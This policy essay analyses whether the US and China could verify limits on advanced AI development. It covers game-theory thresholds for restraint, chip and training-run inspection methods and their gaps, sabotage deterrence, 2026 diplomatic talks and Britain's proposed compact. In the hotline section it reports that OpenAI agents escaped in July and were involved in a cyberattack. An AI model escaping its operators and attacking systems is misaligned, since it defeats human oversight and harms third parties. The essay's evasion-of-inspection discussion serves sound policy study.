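If racing alone pays 5 instead of 3, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and without inspections no amount of trust makes restraint worthwhile. With inspections, A can expect 5 − 3d from cheating while B holds back. Even if A is certain that B will hold back, A will do the same only if 4 > 5 − 3d, which means d > 1/3. Repeating the steps above gives a threshold of p > 2(1 − d)/(1 + d), which is about 22% when d = 0.8.

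| Chance of catching a cheat in time (d) | Trust needed if racing alone pays 3 | Trust needed if racing alone pays 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | Restraint never pays |
| 30% | 52% | Restraint never pays |
| 50% | 40% | 67% |
| 80% | 18% | 22% |
| 95% | 5% | 5% |

With good inspections, it hardly matters whether the rival is frightened or insincere. B can do the same calculation, so better inspections also make B more likely to hold back.

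However, detecting a cheat is only part of the delay before other states can respond. Suppose a secret project needs eight months to build a system that nobody else can match. If inspectors find it after five months, other states have three months to respond. If they spend four months arguing over the evidence, their response comes a month too late. The 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk alerted Washington, but US officials had no way to confirm what had happened.

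The other side must also be able to respond to cheating, and a country that keeps its idle chips under seal can resume development much faster than one that has dismantled its data centres. False alarms could also end an agreement. If the chance of that is 10% each year, the agreement has only a 35% chance of lasting ten years.

Stafford and Trager's model of technology-sharing deals also finds that a deal can hold even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly. They suggest that a leader can probably hide a discovery only by keeping it out of its commercial products, which costs it money. This is less reassuring for companies that already keep their strongest models in house. Stafford and Trager also note that only nine of the roughly 40 countries able to build nuclear weapons have done so, and they partly credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

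### What inspectors could check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could check compliance with rules on AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips. It describes six largely independent layers of verification. One consists of security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers.

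No layer has to be very good on its own. If each of the six had a 25% chance of catching a violation, independently of the others, the chance that at least one did would be 82%. But a state that planned to cheat would prepare for all six. It could, for instance, put smuggled chips in an undeclared building and escape every device that inspectors had attached to its declared ones.

Baker and colleagues warn that many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not gone through demanding tests. States could use some of the methods much sooner than others.

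| What to check | How | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | Satellite images, heat and electricity use | Usable now |
| Numbers of chips | Factory and sales records, then counts on site | Usable now, if states grant access |
| What staff know | Interviews, informants and protected whistleblowers | Usable now, but much harder in a dictatorship |
| Past training runs | Records that inspectors check by repeating parts of the run | Needs development and testing |
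| What chips are doing now | Devices that monitor network traffic or power use | Needs development and testing |
| Rules enforced by the chips themselves | Security features in new chips | Years away, because makers must design the chips and replace old ones |

Electricity use is hard to hide at the largest sites. A data centre with 100,000 chips like Nvidia's H100 needs about 140 megawatts, roughly as much as 120,000 American homes. Satellite images can show the construction site, power lines and cooling equipment, but not whether the chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

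The easiest place to start counting chips is the factory, because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. Chips are harder to track after they leave. Nvidia could not at first find about 50,000 of the chips it had sold to Megaspeed, even though it could visit the warehouses. A treaty would also have to cover China's own chipmakers, whose output Beijing may not want to reveal.

Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, describes how inspectors could check what a large group of chips had done:

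1. During training, the chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model.
2. The developer keeps a record of the data and code that turned each snapshot into the next.
3. Inspectors pick some of the intervals between snapshots at random and repeat that part of the training.
4. If their result matches the next snapshot, the record of that interval is probably genuine.

Inspectors would need to repeat only a random sample of the run's intervals. If a developer had falsified 5% of the intervals and inspectors checked 50, they would have a 92% chance of finding at least one false record.

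Inspectors who repeated even part of a training run could learn the developer's methods, so they would need a computer that reports only whether the results match. Both governments would have to trust that computer, so neither could build it alone. The system would also rely on cryptography to show that nobody had altered the records. Its designers would have to choose algorithms carefully, because Anthropic and OpenAI have not named the ones in which they recently found weaknesses.

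### What inspectors would probably miss

Small sites are the first gap. In practice, an H100 chip can perform roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations, the size at which California's safety law begins to apply, would take about 29 days on 100,000 chips and about 58 days on 50,000, the number Nvidia could not find. A hidden site with 1,000 chips would need almost eight years, but it would use only about as much electricity as 1,200 homes.

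Better training methods could make that small site dangerous. If researchers cut the computing power needed for a given capability by two-thirds every year, then after two years the hidden site could match today's run in less than 11 months. States therefore have to tighten the limit on chips over time or limit research as well.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose doing both in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. At the rate above, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the limit, so a group small enough to escape monitoring would be of little use to a cheat. They would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes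 the agreement harder to verify.

Counting chips is much easier than finding out what researchers have discovered, because a few people can work out a better training method and keep it secret. To enforce a ban on research, governments would have to watch what scientists write and whom they work with, and many governments would abuse that power. Baker and colleagues also call for protections against such abuse in the verification methods they describe.

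Internal use is hard to detect from outside. A data centre looks the same, and may use just as much electricity, when a company stops serving customers there and lets its AI agents run research experiments instead. To enforce a 60-day wait before internal use, both countries would need evaluators inside the companies, but Beijing would have little reason to trust evaluators chosen by an American company or agency.

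States could therefore verify a limit on the largest training runs long before they could verify a limit on how fast AI improves itself.

### Threatening sabotage

A state that cannot inspect its rival might threaten it instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, describe a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one country tried to dominate the others with superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin by spying on it and secretly spoiling training runs, then move to open cyberattacks and finally bomb the data centres. Since every major power could do this, none could expect to dominate the others.

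Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks oppose an American crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'* quotes their objection that such a programme "assumes that rivals will acquiesce to an enduring imbalance or omnicide". Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, agrees that states might have a strong motive to act first. If AI could do most jobs, computing power would largely determine a country's economic strength, and a government that waited to see what its rival's AI could do might be too late to stop it.

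In the race game, the threat of sabotage could make states more willing to hold back. Suppose racing alone is worth 5 and the chance of catching a cheat in time is 50%. State A then has to be more than 67% sure that B will hold back before it does so itself. If sabotage leaves a caught cheat with 0 instead of 2, the threshold falls to 40%. This assumes that the saboteur still gets 2, which would be far too optimistic if sabotage started a war.

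Sabotage may also fail to stop a project for long. Its researchers would keep their knowledge, and they could store copies of the model elsewhere. If each attack delayed the project by only two months, a rival would have to attack six times a year to keep it from advancing. If each attack had a 10% chance of leading to war, the chance of war within the year would be 47%.

It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. Everyone can recognise a nuclear strike, but a bid for superintelligence might look like a series of ordinary training runs, each a little more successful than the last. A government could cross its rival's line without knowing where it was. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make clear in advance how they would escalate, and to build data centres away from cities. But announcing a line would encourage a rival to go right up to it.

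Deterrence is supposed to replace trust, but it also requires some. A state will hold back under threat only if it expects its rivals to leave it alone when it does. Those rivals need a way to see that it is holding back, but the threat of bombing encourages it to scatter and bury the data centres that inspectors would need to find. Sabotage might work as a punishment for breaking an agreement that inspectors can check. Without such an agreement, sabotage could cause the war that Katzke and Futerman warn of in *The Manhattan Trap*.

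### Washington and Beijing

The US and China are still far from any agreement to limit AI. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) traces their current talks to a summit in May and describes them as the first on AI under the Trump administration. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that export controls on chips were not discussed.

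Before he met Xi in Washington, Trump played down the chances of anything more, saying that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). But the governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. They would also speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

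Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The White House announced that both countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but a Chinese government statement on the same deal, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls it AI. This mismatch is a reason not to rely on one government's account of what both have accepted, even though the name itself hardly matters.

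The U.S.-China channel for AI incidents was still a plan in mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and keep them under human oversight. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) adds that the governments planned to share their best methods for testing models. Neither plan would let one country check the other's tests.

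A hotline can help prevent misunderstandings, though it cannot detect cheating. If the OpenAI agents that escaped in July had broken into a Chinese company, Beijing might have taken it for an American attack, and a quick call could have eased tensions. But OpenAI did not find evidence of its agents' involvement until a week after the attack had peaked, so Washington would have had nothing to report during that week. A hotline also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon.

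Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day Trump sounded more favourable to rules, saying that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" (jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026). Ordoñez found little in Trump's press conference about what the meetings had produced (*Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

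China's record of the meeting doesn't make clear what those guardrails are. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) reports that the Chinese account included a pledge of more cooperation on AI, and jacquesthibs found it short and lacking in detail. The two governments have not published a common text, so the phrase "joint guardrails" comes only from one president's description of the conversation.

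In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent says Trump and Xi agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This goes further than the November 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But compliance would be extremely hard to verify, because an inspector could not tell from a missile's flight whether an officer had weighed the decision to launch or had approved a computer's recommendation in two seconds.

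Competition continued that week. Three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent abroad, AsiaOne reports. Bessent said that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that competition would not affect the military agreement. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

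### What China's leaders fear

China might limit AI for its own reasons, whatever it promises Washington. Four days before Trump's remark about guardrails, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, published an article that warned of an "intelligence explosion" and said AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs cites Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy, who considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But the article does not call for slowing down, and some readers think it reflects the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

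The Chinese government had already begun to treat AI as a possible source of disasters. Zhang and colleagues report that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. A framework that Chinese officials updated that September includes preventing loss of control among its principles but is not binding. Chinese law requires companies to register public AI services and pass a security assessment before releasing them, but those rules mainly target forbidden content and ordinary security problems.

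Chinese companies meanwhile talk openly about recursive self-improvement. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". China's leaders, like America's, may therefore be torn between fear of the technology and reluctance to slow their own companies. If that fear is genuine, the race between the two countries is closer to an assurance game than to a prisoner's dilemma, and moderately good inspections might be enough. Someone who thinks the *Qiushi* article was meant to lull foreigners should want better inspections.

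### Britain's Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, the UK Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand*, in which Andy Burnham called for nations to accept that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain hopes to bring more countries into an agreement, and Burnham plans to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use of AI.

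The G20 has the right members because it includes both the United States and China. The promise of independent checks could matter more than the rest of the compact, provided inspectors may enter data centres and see records that a government would prefer to hide. A promise of human oversight alone would be about as hard to enforce as the promise in the Biological Weapons Convention.

The G20 works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding, so any large member could reduce the compact to general principles. Trump's opposition to global regulation makes that likely. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Britain would then ask other countries to accept independent checks before Parliament had made them compulsory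 at home.
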